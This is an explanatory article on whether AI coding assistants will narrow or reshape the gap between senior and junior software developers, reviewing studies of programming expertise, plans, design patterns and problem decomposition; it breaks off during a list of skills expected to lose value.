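# Whether large language models will change the distinction between senior and junior software developers

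## What senior and junior mean, and what coding assistants do

At software companies, junior developers are programmers at the start of their careers. Senior developers have years of experience and wider responsibility, which usually includes making design decisions, checking other people's code and helping newcomers. Since about 2021, both have had coding assistants that use large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. These assistants can write working code from a description in ordinary English, and many developers now rely on them.

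Whether coding assistants will change the distinction between senior and junior developers depends on what separates the two. Experiments since about 1980 point mainly to two habits. Experienced programmers recall solutions that have worked before, which psychologists call programming plans, and they break a task into parts they already know how to build. Coding assistants supply many of those solutions, and the newest ones also do some of the breaking down. Beginners may therefore catch up. Alternatively, experience may come to matter mainly for the work assistants do badly, and beginners could fall further behind.

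Whether language models change the distinction between senior and junior developers affects which skills are worth years of practice, whom employers should hire and what to pay them, and where future staff will come from. O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, argued in an essay that companies will still need senior developers, and that a company without juniors has no way to develop them.

### Four meanings of "senior"

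"Senior" can refer to a developer's job title, years of work, expertise, or familiarity with one codebase, the source code that a team shares and changes. Expertise here means measured or judged skill at a task, regardless of title or age.

O'Reilly expects a junior developer to know one or two programming languages, a few basic algorithms and the common tools, and to be capable of a little teamwork. It expects a senior developer to know a language more deeply and handle serious debugging, but also to work on large projects and old code, understand what the business needs, mentor others, and take responsibility for major decisions. Much of the senior list has little to do with writing code. Years of work are easier to count than these abilities, and *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024) describes them as the most common way to define a software professional's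 experience, for instance in job postings. Some researchers put more weight on experience with the particular codebase. *An Empirical Study on Method-Level Performance Evolution in Open-Source Java Projects* (2025) scores developers on several measures and gives the largest weight, 0.3, to contributions to the project at hand, compared with 0.25 for contributions across all projects.

Ines, an invented developer, has written payments software at a bank for twelve years and holds the title of senior engineer. When she moves to a company that makes booking software for hospitals, she keeps the title and still has twelve years of experience. She might score in the middle of the team on a timed programming test, because she spent the last five of those years making small changes to a system she knew well. She is also a beginner on the hospital code, and needs a day to find the file that double-books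 rooms when the clocks change, which a colleague two years out of university can point to immediately. She also has little domain expertise, which is an understanding of the problem the software must solve (here, how hospitals allocate rooms in practice).

So Ines is senior by title and years of experience, average by test score, and knows this codebase less well than the junior developer. A coding assistant could affect these four measures differently. One that can search and explain the hospital code might help her catch up with the junior developer's knowledge of it in a week without improving her test score.

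### Do years of experience predict skill?

Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, surveyed 335 developers in three samples: 122 randomly chosen users of two popular programming sites, 127 active Java programmers, and 86 veterans aged 55 or over, with a median of 35 years' programming experience. Everyone stated their years of experience and rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 6 (expert). Years of experience correlated at least moderately with general self-rating in the two younger samples, but not among the veterans. This may be partly because the veterans rated themselves 5.3 on average, which left little room for those with more experience to rate themselves higher. In every sample, years of Java experience correlated strongly with self-rated Java skill.

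Baltes and Diehl then asked the Java programmers and the veterans to rate their Java skill again, this time with a written description of each level from novice to expert. The veterans rated themselves higher than before, but the active Java programmers' ratings did not change significantly. Self-ratings therefore depend partly on how the question is asked. Baltes and Diehl concluded that whether years of experience can stand in for expertise depends on the group. However, the survey did not test anyone's skill, so this conclusion rests on comparing self-reports with each other.

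Their explanation comes from the psychology of expert performance. Once people do a job acceptably, more of the same work improves their performance little. Further improvement takes deliberate practice, which means challenging tasks and feedback on the results. Of the 205 respondents who answered a question on decline, 41.5% had seen their own programming performance or a colleague's get worse over time, and they blamed lost motivation and changes at work more often than age. Respondents also expected experts to do more than write code. When Baltes and Diehl asked which tasks an expert should be good at, 95 answers mentioned designing a system's architecture, 91 writing code, and 52 understanding requirements. The skill respondents named most often was problem-solving, which included breaking a large problem into small ones.

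In *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) tested 104 professional Java developers from two companies, in Poland and Ukraine. The companies had already labelled each developer junior, intermediate or senior, and each level typically cost 20% more than the one below. Each developer worked through five small programming tasks, most of them changes to existing code. The correlation between the company's label and the resulting skill score was only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For years of experience, it was 0.28. A client who chose the higher-ranked of two developers would have got the more skilled one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by choosing at random. Of the seniors, 26% were in the lowest quarter for skill.

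Seniors did, however, outperform juniors on the two hardest tasks. On the hardest, a bug fix and extension in software for medical laboratory orders, 4% of juniors and 20% of seniors reached a correct solution. On the next hardest, 22% of juniors and 47% of seniors did. Intermediates did about as well as seniors on both, so the labels separated juniors from everyone else, but only on difficult work. Jørgensen and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may use "senior" to mean someone who can work without support, which a short test does not measure.

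Three more studies found little or no effect of years:

- In 2017 Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, pooled ten experiments with 115 programmers from four companies and three universities. Years in industry had no visible effect on code quality or productivity. Programming experience from university did help, and so did familiarity with the testing and editing tools.
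- Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, used records from a training course in which 1,356 developers wrote the same ten programs between 1995 and 2006. Those with three or more years of experience were no faster overall and made no fewer mistakes. The exception was speed in two languages, Java and C++.
- Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, asked 37 people, most of them students, to read short Java programs and work out the output. Correct answers per minute correlated at 0.15 with years of programming, and at 0.59 with how people ranked themselves against their peers.

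All of these tasks were short. The course exercises that Shrikanth and colleagues analysed were mostly statistical programs of 100 to 200 lines, with the formulas and test cases supplied, and a developer could typically finish one in an afternoon. Such exercises leave out most of O'Reilly's senior list, including working with old code, clarifying a customer's muddled request and persuading colleagues. The results are good evidence that years of experience are a poor predictor of how well someone codes a small, well-specified task, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a senior's job.

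Studies of real projects give mixed results on whether more experienced developers write better code. *Evaluating the Impact of Developer Experience on Code Quality* (Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo, 2024) reviewed 18 studies and separated years in the profession from experience on a particular project. Three studies used career years; two found better code with more experience and one found no relation. Fifteen used project experience; eight found better code with more of it, three found worse code and four found nothing clear. The three negative results all came from studies that counted warning signs in the code, such as poor structure, while most of the positive ones came from studies that counted actual bugs. *Aged to Perfection?* (2025), by the same researchers, examined career experience using 401 code repositories by 98 freelance developers. The most experienced group had the fewest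 problems in their code and the middle group had the most, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Earlier research had compared whole files or modules. *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) examined who had contributed to the fragments of code that developers later repaired to fix bugs, and found that an author's experience with the particular file mattered more than general experience.

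If a trial of an AI tool groups programmers by years of experience, both groups will include skilled and unskilled people, so the trial may obscure a real difference in what the tool does for skilled and unskilled programmers.

### How a language model writes code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. To train one, a company runs enormous amounts of text through it, including public source code, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The company then trains the model further on instructions paired with good answers, and on programming tasks where a computer can run the code and reward the model when the tests pass.

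To produce code, the model processes its context, which is the request plus any files or earlier messages the tool has added. It computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Many recent models generate working notes in the same way before they start on the answer.

If the code so far sets a total to zero and opens a loop over a list of prices, the most likely continuation adds each price to the total, because many programs in the training data do that. An experienced programmer knows this small solution from memory, and the tool gives it to a beginner too. But if the hospital rounds its charges in an odd way and nobody has put that rule into the context, the most likely code is the usual code, which is wrong for this hospital. Since the procedure doesn't guarantee a correct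 program, a person or a test has to check the result.

### What each kind of tool leaves to the person

A completion assistant suggests the next lines of code as the developer types. The editor sends the model the code around the cursor and shows the suggestion in grey. The developer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. The developer still decides what to build, how to divide it and where each piece goes, and judges the suggestions a few lines at a time.

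With a chat assistant, the developer describes a problem, chooses which code to show, and gets back a function or a whole file, often with an explanation. The developer then has to fit the answer into the project, run it and bring back any error messages. The developer can also ask for a plan, so the assistant can do some of the work of dividing the problem into parts.

A coding agent takes an instruction, then reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself over many steps. The model inside works as before, but the surrounding software runs some of its output as commands, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. To fix the double-booked rooms, an agent might search for the booking code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change a file, run the test, and try another change if it fails. It can then open a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that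 others review before anyone merges it. Ines would still have to describe the fault clearly, decide whether the fix suits the hospital, and judge a change of perhaps several hundred lines that no colleague wrote.

Reviewing AI code is awkward for a junior. O'Reilly quotes Nat Torkington's point that juniors who hand in AI code without reviewing it leave the review to a senior. To avoid that, they have to review code they didn't write, a task that used to come later in a career.

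### Three separate questions

If AI narrows the gap in output between junior and senior developers, economists call this skill compression. Researchers look for it by giving some developers an AI assistant and comparing how much juniors and seniors gain.

AI could change which skills separate senior from junior developers even if the gap in their output stayed the same size. For instance, recalling a solution might come to matter less and spotting a wrong one more. To detect such a change, researchers have to observe how developers work as well as count what they finish.

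The evidence on whether AI changes who gets hired and trained comes from payrolls and job advertisements. Employers' budgets and expectations affect both as much as what the tools can do.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose an assistant made juniors as fast as seniors at routine changes. One employer might see juniors as a bargain and hire more of them. Another might give the routine changes to an agent, keep a few seniors to check the results, and hire no juniors.

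## What experienced programmers remember

In 1981 the psychologist Beth Adelson gave novice and expert programmers 16 lines of code to memorise. The lines came in random order, and over several rounds participants recalled as many as they could, in any order. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming*, explains that the lines made up three complete programs, but also fell into five groups according to their control words, such as words that start a loop. Adelson did not tell participants about either arrangement. People tend to recall related items together, so the order of recall shows how they grouped the lines. The novices grouped lines with similar syntax, while the experts worked out from the scrambled lines which ones belonged to the same program and grouped them that way.

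Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, recounts experiments in which chess masters remembered more pieces than novices from a meaningful position, but no more from a random one. Expert programmers likewise remember a working program better than novices do, but lose this advantage when its lines are in random order. The experts seem to store several lines as one meaningful unit, since better memory in general would not explain the loss.

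McKeithen and colleagues (1981), whose work Davies also describes, found such units even when people recalled single words. They asked people to learn the reserved words of a programming language and recall them over 25 trials. Some beginners grouped the words into English phrases, such as "bits of string", while experts grouped words that are used together in a program, such as "if", "then" and "else".

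### Programming plans

These experiments did not show what the units contain. In 1984, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* that experts have two types of knowledge. Programming plans are generic program fragments for common small goals, such as keeping a running total. Rules of programming discourse are conventions for combining plans so that other people can follow the result. One rule is that the name of a variable, a labelled place to store a value, should reflect the variable's purpose. One of their test programs broke this rule with a variable called LeastLetter, which ended up holding the letter that came latest in the alphabet. The program ran correctly, but a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand it.

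The theory draws on research into how people understand stories. Readers know what usually happens in a restaurant, so if a character orders soup and later leaves, they assume the character ate it and paid. A programmer who recognises part of a plan can fill in the rest in the same way. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) describes the plan for a counter, a whole number that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time a loop repeats. An expert who reads `count = 0` therefore expects `count = count + 1` further down.

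### The averaging problem

Soloway's standard example is a program that reads whole numbers, stops when the user enters 99999, and prints the average of the numbers before it. The goals are to input the numbers, add them up, count them and output the average. An expert already has a plan for reading and adding up. In the code below, `read()` asks the user for the next number:

```
total = 0
number = read()
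while number != 99999:
    total = total + number
    number = read()
```

The plan for counting is almost the same:

```
count = 0
number = read()
while number != 99999:
    count = count + 1
    number = read()
```

The user enters each number only once, so running one loop after the other would not work. The programmer has to merge the plans into a single loop, and then add a plan for the output:

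```
total = 0
count = 0
number = read()
while number != 99999:
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    number = read()
if count > 0:
    print(total / count)
else:
    print("no numbers entered")
```

The test `count > 0` belongs to another stock plan, a guard. If the user enters 99999 straight away, the count is zero, and dividing by zero would crash the program. The guard follows the loop, so it is easier to add than a plan that has to go inside it.

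The same plans solve problems that look different. Soloway gives the example of a program that reads a series of Ts and Fs, stops at a "#", and prints "T" only if every input was a T. Like the averaging program, it needs a loop with a stop value, a variable that changes as the loop runs, and a guard for the case with no input. A programmer who notices this can reuse most of the averaging program.

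According to Soloway, beginners mostly cope with the individual statements of a language and get stuck on combining them. One student tried to average daily rainfall with a program that was also supposed to reject negative amounts. In simplified form, the student wrote:

```
rain = read()
while rain < 0:
    rain = read()
while rain != 99999:
    total = total + rain
    count = count + 1
    rain = read()
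```

Both loops are sensible plans, but the student put one after the other instead of merging them. The program stops checking for negative numbers once it gets an acceptable number. If the user enters 4, -2, 6 and 99999, it gives an average of 2.67 instead of 5. Soloway cites analyses of thousands of student programs which suggest that students have trouble exactly where they must merge plans.

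Merging can trip up experts too. The correction that Soloway printed moves the check inside the main loop, but if the user responds to a rejected number by entering 99999, the program adds 99999 to the rainfall. This version avoids both mistakes:

```
rain = read()
while rain != 99999:
    if rain >= 0:
        total = total + rain
        count = count + 1
    rain = read()
```

A beginner who gets such loops from a completion assistant may still have to notice when a check is in the wrong place.

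Part of the difficulty came from the languages. The standard loop in Pascal, then a common teaching language, required programmers to read a number before the loop and another at the end of each pass, as in the code above. Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich (1983) found that people preferred to read a number and then process it, and that people wrote correct programs more often in a modified Pascal that let them leave a loop in the middle.

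### Programs that break the usual plans

If experts read code by recognising plans, a correct program that avoids the usual plans should confuse them. In *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* (1983), Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold tested this on students with at least two semesters of programming. Each student saw one of two averaging programs, with the starting value of the count left blank. Nobody told them what the program was for.

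One program used an ordinary guard to keep 99999 out of the total, so the missing value was 0. The other let 99999 into both the total and the count, and made up for it in advance:

```
total = -99999
count = ____
repeat:
    number = read()
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
until number == 99999
average = total / count
```

Here the missing value is -1. Of the 47 students given the ordinary program, 37 answered correctly. Only 3 of the 44 given the odd one did, and those 3 took about four minutes on average, compared with a little over two for those who solved the ordinary one. Yet the odd program is shorter, and it scores as easier to understand on standard measures of complexity.

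*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 professionals as the subjects of Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 experiments. The students filled in missing lines in programs, some of which followed the usual plans and some of which did not. Overall, the advanced students got 61% right and the novices 48%. Davies reports that the advanced students did better only on the programs that followed the usual plans. On the others, as the theory predicted, they tended to fill in the line that the usual plan called for, even where it was wrong.

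In a memory task, the professionals saw each program three times and tried to reproduce it word for word, adding to their answer or correcting it after the later viewings. The conventional and unconventional versions of each program differed in only two lines. The professionals recalled these lines earlier and more often in the version that fitted the usual plan.

However, many of the "experts" in this research would have counted as juniors at a software company. They were often older students or people who taught an introductory course. *An Initial Study to Develop an Empirical Test for Software Engineering Expertise* (Sim, Ratanotayanon et al., 2006) also points out that the best-known experiments used programs of about 100 lines, and sometimes only 10 or 12. The experiments are therefore good evidence that plans separate beginners from people with a few years of practice, but weaker evidence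 about what separates junior developers from senior ones.

### Connecting code to its purpose

Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, did test working programmers. They recruited 20 professionals with a median of seven years' experience, and 20 students who had just finished a first course in Pascal. Everyone studied a 135-line program about student records for 15 minutes. It contained nine procedures, which are named parts that each do one job. The researchers then took the program away and asked 11 sets of questions, including these:

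| What people had to do | Professionals | Novices | Maximum | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the goals of the whole program | 6.15 | 5.50 | 7 | No |
| Describe the goals of two procedures | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 | Yes |
| Explain how those procedures achieve their goals | 2.90 | 0.85 | 4 | Yes |
| Label the simplest code fragments | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4 | No |
| Label more complex fragments, such as a sort | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4 | Yes |
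| Match procedures to the procedures they call | 6.03 | 3.40 | 7 | Yes |
| Match variables to the procedures that contain them | 5.63 | 1.65 | 10 | Yes |

The novices knew roughly what the program was for, and after one course they could recognise a line that adds 1 to a counter. They had much more trouble explaining which code served which goal, and how. Anyone who reviews a change has to connect the code to its goals in this way, whether a colleague or a coding agent wrote it.

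The novices' small stock of plans explains only part of the gap. They also missed many of the calls between procedures, even though these were visible in the code. Fix and colleagues suggest that novices read code in a different order and are worse at working out in their heads what it will do. Earlier research had found that advanced programmers follow a program in the order it would run.

The task was also slightly artificial. Some of the professionals said they normally read code for a reason, such as finding a bug, and did not know what to concentrate on. The experiment shows that professionals can build a detailed picture of a program in 15 minutes, but at work they might learn only the part they need to change.

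### When plans are not enough

Détienne found direct signs that experienced programmers use plans. When they read a Pascal program one instruction at a time and said what they expected next, a whole-number variable called "I" was enough to make them expect a counter and a loop. After reading a program, some misremembered a counter called J as I, and one recalled a part of a stock-management program that such programs usually have but this one didn't.

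The same habit can cause programmers to miss mistakes. In one of Détienne's experiments, experts looking for bugs in someone else's program overlooked some errors because they strongly expected a certain value and never checked whether it was there. Détienne thought this was even more likely when programmers read their own code.

Experts also use other kinds of knowledge. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Nancy Pennington, programmers who had just read a short program answered questions about the order in which its steps run faster and more accurately than questions about what the steps were for. This doesn't fit well with the theory that experts understand a program mainly by recognising the purpose of its parts. After modifying a program, though, the programmers understood more about its purpose and less about the order of its steps. The results also depended on the language, with Cobol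 programmers doing better than Fortran programmers on questions about how data moves through a program.

Plans also help less as programs get more complicated. Détienne cites a 1986 study by Robert Rist in which experts described programs almost entirely in terms of plans, but relied on them less when the programs were complex. When experts see nothing familiar, they run the code in their heads with example values and work out its purpose from the results. They also do this with familiar code if they suspect its parts affect each other. In an experiment by Détienne and Soloway, experts traced averaging programs step by step even when the code followed the usual plans, apparently because they had learned that a counter in a loop often causes trouble.

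Experts recognise familiar code and trace how the rest works. In a study by Littman and colleagues (1986), some experienced programmers traced how the parts of a program interacted before they changed it. Détienne considers this the most effective approach, because it stops people from changing one part without noticing how that affects another.

Davies argued from eight experiments that people become experts partly by collecting more plans and partly, in the later stages, by reorganising the plans they already have. If so, a beginner who looked up a plan, or got it from a tool, would gain only part of what an expert knows.

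### From plans to design patterns

Plans were originally tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and often cannot put into words. Soloway wanted teachers to codify them so that students could learn them from a text, and described a library of named plans for introductory courses. Teachers have since built courses and tools around the idea. *PLAID* (2025) describes an approach that gives beginners ready-made plans for web scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically) so that they can write useful programs sooner.

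In 1994 Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides published *Design Patterns*, a catalogue of 23 arrangements of program parts that solve recurring design problems. They took the idea of a pattern from the architect Christopher Alexander, who had catalogued good solutions in buildings and towns. Each entry names the pattern, describes the problem and the arrangement that solves it, and discusses the drawbacks. A plan such as the running total takes a few lines, while a design pattern usually involves several classes (units of code that combine data with the operations on it). Psychologists tested for plans in experiments, whereas Gamma and colleagues chose designs that programmers had already used in more than one real system.

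One of the 23, called Observer, is for cases where several parts of a program need to know when something changes. Suppose a hospital moves a booking to another room, and the display by the door and the cleaning rota both need updating. The simplest code names them directly:

```
class Booking:
    def move(self, room):
        self.room = room
        door_display.update(self)
        cleaning_rota.update(self)
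```

With Observer, the booking keeps a list of whatever needs updating:

```
class Booking:
    def __init__(self):
        self.observers = []

    def subscribe(self, observer):
        self.observers.append(observer)

    def move(self, room):
        self.room = room
        for observer in self.observers:
            observer.update(self)
```

If the hospital later wants to text patients about room changes, a programmer can write the text-message code and add it to the list with `subscribe`, without changing `Booking`. But nobody can tell from `move` what will happen when a booking changes. To find out, a programmer has to search the rest of the code for calls to `subscribe`. Letovsky and Soloway had already shown in 1986 that programs are hard to understand when the pieces of one plan are far apart. The simple version is probably better for a program that will only ever have a door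 display and a cleaning rota.

Lutz Prechelt and colleagues tested this trade-off in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions* (2001). They wrote two versions of each of four small programs, one with design patterns and one with a simpler design that did the same job. Twenty-nine professional software engineers did maintenance tasks on paper, such as adding a feature. They did some of the tasks before a course on patterns and some after it.

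In most of the nine tasks, the patterns helped, because the engineers either finished sooner or took no longer and ended up with a more flexible program. In a few tasks, the simpler version was quicker to change or led to fewer errors. Prechelt and colleagues had expected most of these cases, because the program did not need all the flexibility that the pattern offered. But Observer also caused difficulty in a program where it had seemed well justified. Decorator, a pattern that adds features to an object by wrapping it in another, helped even though the program did not need all the flexibility it offered.

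Prechelt and colleagues concluded that programmers should probably choose the pattern unless they have a clear reason to prefer something simpler, since new requirements often turn up unexpectedly. Whether that is good advice depends on how often the flexibility proves useful over a program's life, which a short experiment cannot measure.

Marek Vokáč and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2004 with paid professional consultants, who used a real programming environment instead of paper. This time even people who knew little about patterns understood Observer easily, and to some extent Decorator. Visitor, which moves an operation out of the classes it works on and into a class of its own, caused much confusion. The researchers found that even basic training in patterns could make maintenance faster and better when the program's documentation pointed out which patterns it used.

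## How experienced programmers break a problem down

A programmer who knows hundreds of plans and patterns still has to work out which ones a new system needs and where each belongs. In the late 1970s, researchers began to study this by asking people to design a system while thinking aloud.

In *Planning as a Process of Synthesis*, Atwood, Polson and colleagues (1978) explain that a software designer divides the required functions among modules, which are parts of the program that each meet some of the requirements. The designer also specifies how the modules interact and, often, how the program organises its data. One of their examples is a patient index for a medical centre, which has to give each new patient a number, confirm identities by asking personal questions, limit what each user can see, and move rarely used files to offline storage. In one possible design, one module checks the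 user's access rights, another searches for the patient and another confirms the patient's identity. A programmer works out later how each module does its job.

Atwood and colleagues expected the way people arrive at a design to depend on their experience. An expert who has dealt with many similar problems may remember a design, while someone with moderate experience would have to construct one. A novice would have to use trial and error, and would probably fail, because any interesting problem has too many possibilities to search. On this view, experts break a problem down from scratch only when it is new to them, and otherwise remember the breakdown.

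### Splitting a new problem

Robin Jeffries and colleagues compared experts and novices in *The Processes Involved in Designing Software*, a chapter of John Anderson's collection *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). Everyone designed the same program, which takes the text of a book and a list of terms and produces an index with page numbers.

Both groups split the problem into parts. The experts mostly worked breadth-first, taking every part down to one level of detail before taking any part further. They might first divide the job into storing the terms, searching the text and printing the index, then say a little more about each. A depth-first designer would settle every detail of the search before thinking about printing. This is risky because the search finds terms in page order, while the printed index lists them alphabetically. The program has to collect the page numbers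 for each term before printing, and a designer who finishes the search first may not have allowed for this.

According to the summary in *Cause for alarm?* (Fincher, Petre and colleagues, 2004), the novices had more trouble splitting the problem effectively, solving the parts, and integrating the solutions.

Beth Adelson, the psychologist who ran the experiment on scrambled lines of code, later studied design. In *A Model of Expert Design*, Adelson, Littman and Soloway (1984) observed three designers, each with at least eight years of commercial experience. They asked each to design an electronic mail system with seven commands, including read, reply and delete, in enough detail for professional programmers to build it. None had designed a mail system before, but all had worked on other communications systems. The task took nearly two hours.

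Before starting to design, all three spent about ten minutes describing the system as a user would see it and another ten listing assumptions and constraints, such as the possibility that the number of users could change. Adelson and colleagues thought the designers did this because they were about to search their memories for solutions and needed to know the constraints to find the right ones. If so, the two habits of experts depend on each other, because a designer has to understand the problem fairly well before a remembered solution is useful.

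The designers then kept all parts of the system at about the same level of detail. One of them said, "I'm not going to take something down to its itty bitty conclusion", because he expected to have to change it. He had noticed that people reply to mail, so the reply command might need information from the message that the read command displays. If he had finished the read command first, he might have had to redo it.

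Another reason to keep all the parts at a similar level of detail was that the designers repeatedly ran the unfinished system in their heads to see whether it was complete and consistent. This is hard to do if one part is a vague idea and another is nearly code. When they thought of a detail too early, they made a note and came back to it once the rest of the design had reached that level of detail.

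The study had only three participants and no novices, so it cannot show which of these behaviours come with experience. The designers also knew the field, though not the problem, and might have worked differently in a field they didn't know, such as hospital scheduling.

### Requirements that turn up late

In *Designing the Design Process* (1990), Raymonde Guindon studied professionals designing software to control the lifts in a building. She found that they moved between general structure and fine detail rather than working strictly from the top down. They did so as they discovered requirements that the written problem had not stated.

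The book index shows why this might happen. A designer could be working out the details of the search when they realise that an entry for "mouse" should also cover "mice". The stored list of terms, which had looked finished, then has to change to include variants.

Not everyone accepted that experts are so opportunistic. Lang and Ormerod (1995), in *Control Strategies Used By Expert Program Designers*, found that four expert Prolog programmers mostly worked in a structured way. They called the programmers' approach "children-first" and thought it combined the advantages of purely breadth-first and purely depth-first approaches.

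The disagreement may be partly due to differences in the problems studied. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues (2007) summarise earlier research as showing that experts work from the top down more when a problem is familiar and simple. An expert who already knows what a system needs encounters fewer surprises.

Experts do decompose problems, but Guindon's finding implies that they don't divide a problem first and then solve the parts. They learn what the problem is while dividing it, and sometimes have to divide it again. A beginner given an expert's finished design would have the parts, but might not notice when a new requirement made them wrong.

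A long analysis at the start isn't necessarily a sign of skill either. *Expertise in professional software design* (1998) compared 12 high performers with 12 moderate ones among 40 professionals who worked on a design task. The moderate performers spent more effort analysing requirements, while the high performers planned a little at a time and made more use of feedback on the design so far. This fits Guindon's account better than the twenty minutes of preparation that Adelson and colleagues observed, although three designers are too few to settle the matter.

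There is better evidence that people with more training notice gaps in the requirements. Fincher and colleagues asked students and teachers at 21 institutions in four countries to design an alarm clock that helps students manage their sleep. The instructions were ambiguous in places. The researchers counted people as noticing this if they asked about it or stated an assumption:

| Group | Noticed an ambiguity | Asked a question about one |
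|---|---|---|
| Students who had just learned to write simple programs | 63% | 33% |
| Students about to graduate | 76% | 50% |
| Computing teachers | 89% | 81% |

Beginners and teachers differed more in whether they asked about a gap than in whether they noticed one. Of the beginners who noticed a gap, nearly half made an assumption instead of asking, while only 2 of the 24 teachers did so. The researchers would have missed any assumptions that people didn't mention, and teachers are not the same as senior developers. Still, a wrong assumption at this stage can affect every part of the design.

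### Joining the parts

Lane and VanLehn (2005), in *Teaching the Tacit Knowledge of Programming to Novices with Natural Language Tutoring*, distinguish two problems that the word "decomposition" can cover. The decomposition problem is to identify the goals of a program and the stock solutions that achieve them. The composition problem is to write those solutions and fit them together so that the whole program works, which someone can fail to do even after identifying the right goals and solutions.

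One of their student exercises starts with a whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it, and if it is odd, the program triples it and adds one. This repeats until the number reaches 1. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The program also has to report the length of the sequence and its largest number. The decomposition is fairly obvious: generate the numbers, count them and keep track of the largest. A correct composition looks like this, where the first `if` checks whether the number is even:

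```
number = read()
length = 1
largest = number
while number != 1:
    if number % 2 == 0:
        number = number / 2
    else:
        number = 3 * number + 1
    length = length + 1
    if number > largest:
        largest = number
print(length, largest)
```

The usual plan for a counter starts at 0, but here it has to start at 1 because the program reads the first number before the loop begins. A student who used the usual plan unchanged would get a length of 7 instead of 8, even though the counter and the loop are each correct separately.

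Lane and VanLehn report that in 1985 James Spohrer and Elliot Soloway traced roughly 65% of the bugs in students' programs to errors in merging plans. Spohrer and Soloway examined each student's first program without syntax errors, so they caught mistakes that students might later have fixed. They also left out 25 of about 160 programs because those students had added one plan at a time. The 65% therefore describes beginners who tried to combine all their plans at once, and doesn't measure how often professionals make such errors.

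Two attempts to help students suggest that they can learn to combine plans if they have to do some of it themselves. In one, Mark Guzdial and colleagues built an editor in which students chose plans and then joined them, such as by placing one after another or one inside another. Weaker students produced good working programs with it, but stronger students disliked its restrictions. When students went back to ordinary programming tools, they reused the plans and the ways of joining them.

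Lane and VanLehn built a system that asked students what a program should do next, how to do it and where the step belonged. They compared 12 students who used it with 13 who read the same material. Both groups saw the same solutions built up in stages, but the students who had to answer questions seemed to become better at composing programs. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive.

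### Changing code that already exists

Participants in most of these studies started from scratch, but developers often have to change a system that other people have already divided up. LaToza and colleagues asked 13 people at Carnegie Mellon University to improve the design of jEdit, a text editor with about 55,000 lines of code. They classed three participants as experts and ten as novices. The novices were comfortable with programming and had up to three years in industry, so they were closer to junior developers than to the beginners in most earlier research. Two of the experts had about ten years in industry and the third had three.

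One task concerned folding, which lets a user hide a section of text. jEdit stored a fold level for each line and recalculated it only when other code requested it. After an edit, the editing code requested a line's fold level and discarded the result, solely to trigger the recalculation. The researchers pointed out this odd request and asked for a better design.

Six novices moved the recalculation into a separate procedure and called that instead. This removed the misleading call, but the editing code still had to trigger an update that another component should have handled. One novice only gave the procedure a more accurate name. The two most experienced developers moved the update into the component that holds the text, so the editing code no longer had to trigger it. One of them had worked out that deleting a character can move text and change what belongs in a fold, which explained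 why the update was necessary. The third expert made the same change as the six novices.

In the other task, jEdit updated its status bar six or seven times whenever the user switched files. Four novices deleted calls that looked unnecessary, which risked breaking other features that used the same code. The other six novices found no working solution. All three experts added a switch to hold back updates while the file was changing. LaToza and colleagues concluded that the experts had addressed the causes of the problems, while the novices had addressed only the symptoms.

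The experts chose more carefully what to read and recognised larger units in the code, but they did not read more of it. About a minute into the folding task, one expert saw that the procedure was updating a cache, a store of results kept to avoid recalculating them. One novice was still describing the procedure statement by statement after 51 minutes. Three novices came close to the better design but abandoned it, partly because they feared that the existing code had a purpose they had not found.

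LaToza and colleagues chose what to compare only after watching the sessions, and did not claim statistical significance. They also counted the third expert as an expert partly because that person had made the same status-bar change as the other two, so the comparison on that task is partly circular. Without that person, the contrast rests on two developers. The study describes in detail how senior developers can work, but it is poor evidence of how often they work that way.

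In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) found a similar pattern among 16 professional programmers from one organisation. Each looked for a single error in a program that printed sales reports. In one version, Vessey had deleted a line that switched off a marker after the program moved to a new branch of the company. As a result, the report repeated the branch number on every line from the second branch onwards. A programmer who understood how the whole report worked could suspect the marker, because the fault began only when the branch changed.

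Vessey classed eight programmers as experts because they worked smoothly, seldom needing to recheck clues or return to code they had already read. These programmers looked broadly across the program and thought about how it worked as a system. The others either pursued one possibility in depth or looked broadly without seeing how the parts affected each other. Since Vessey classified the programmers by how they debugged, some difference in debugging between the groups was to be expected. She presented the results as propositions for others to test.

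### What would keep its value if a machine supplied the parts

None of these researchers studied a machine that writes code, so the following predictions are inferences from how people worked without one.

Some skills should lose value:

- Writing familiar small parts, such as a counter or a search procedure, from memory.
- Remembering the standard design for a common type of system. If experts retrieve such designs whole, as Atwood and colleagues thought, a model trained on many similar systems may be able to supply them too.
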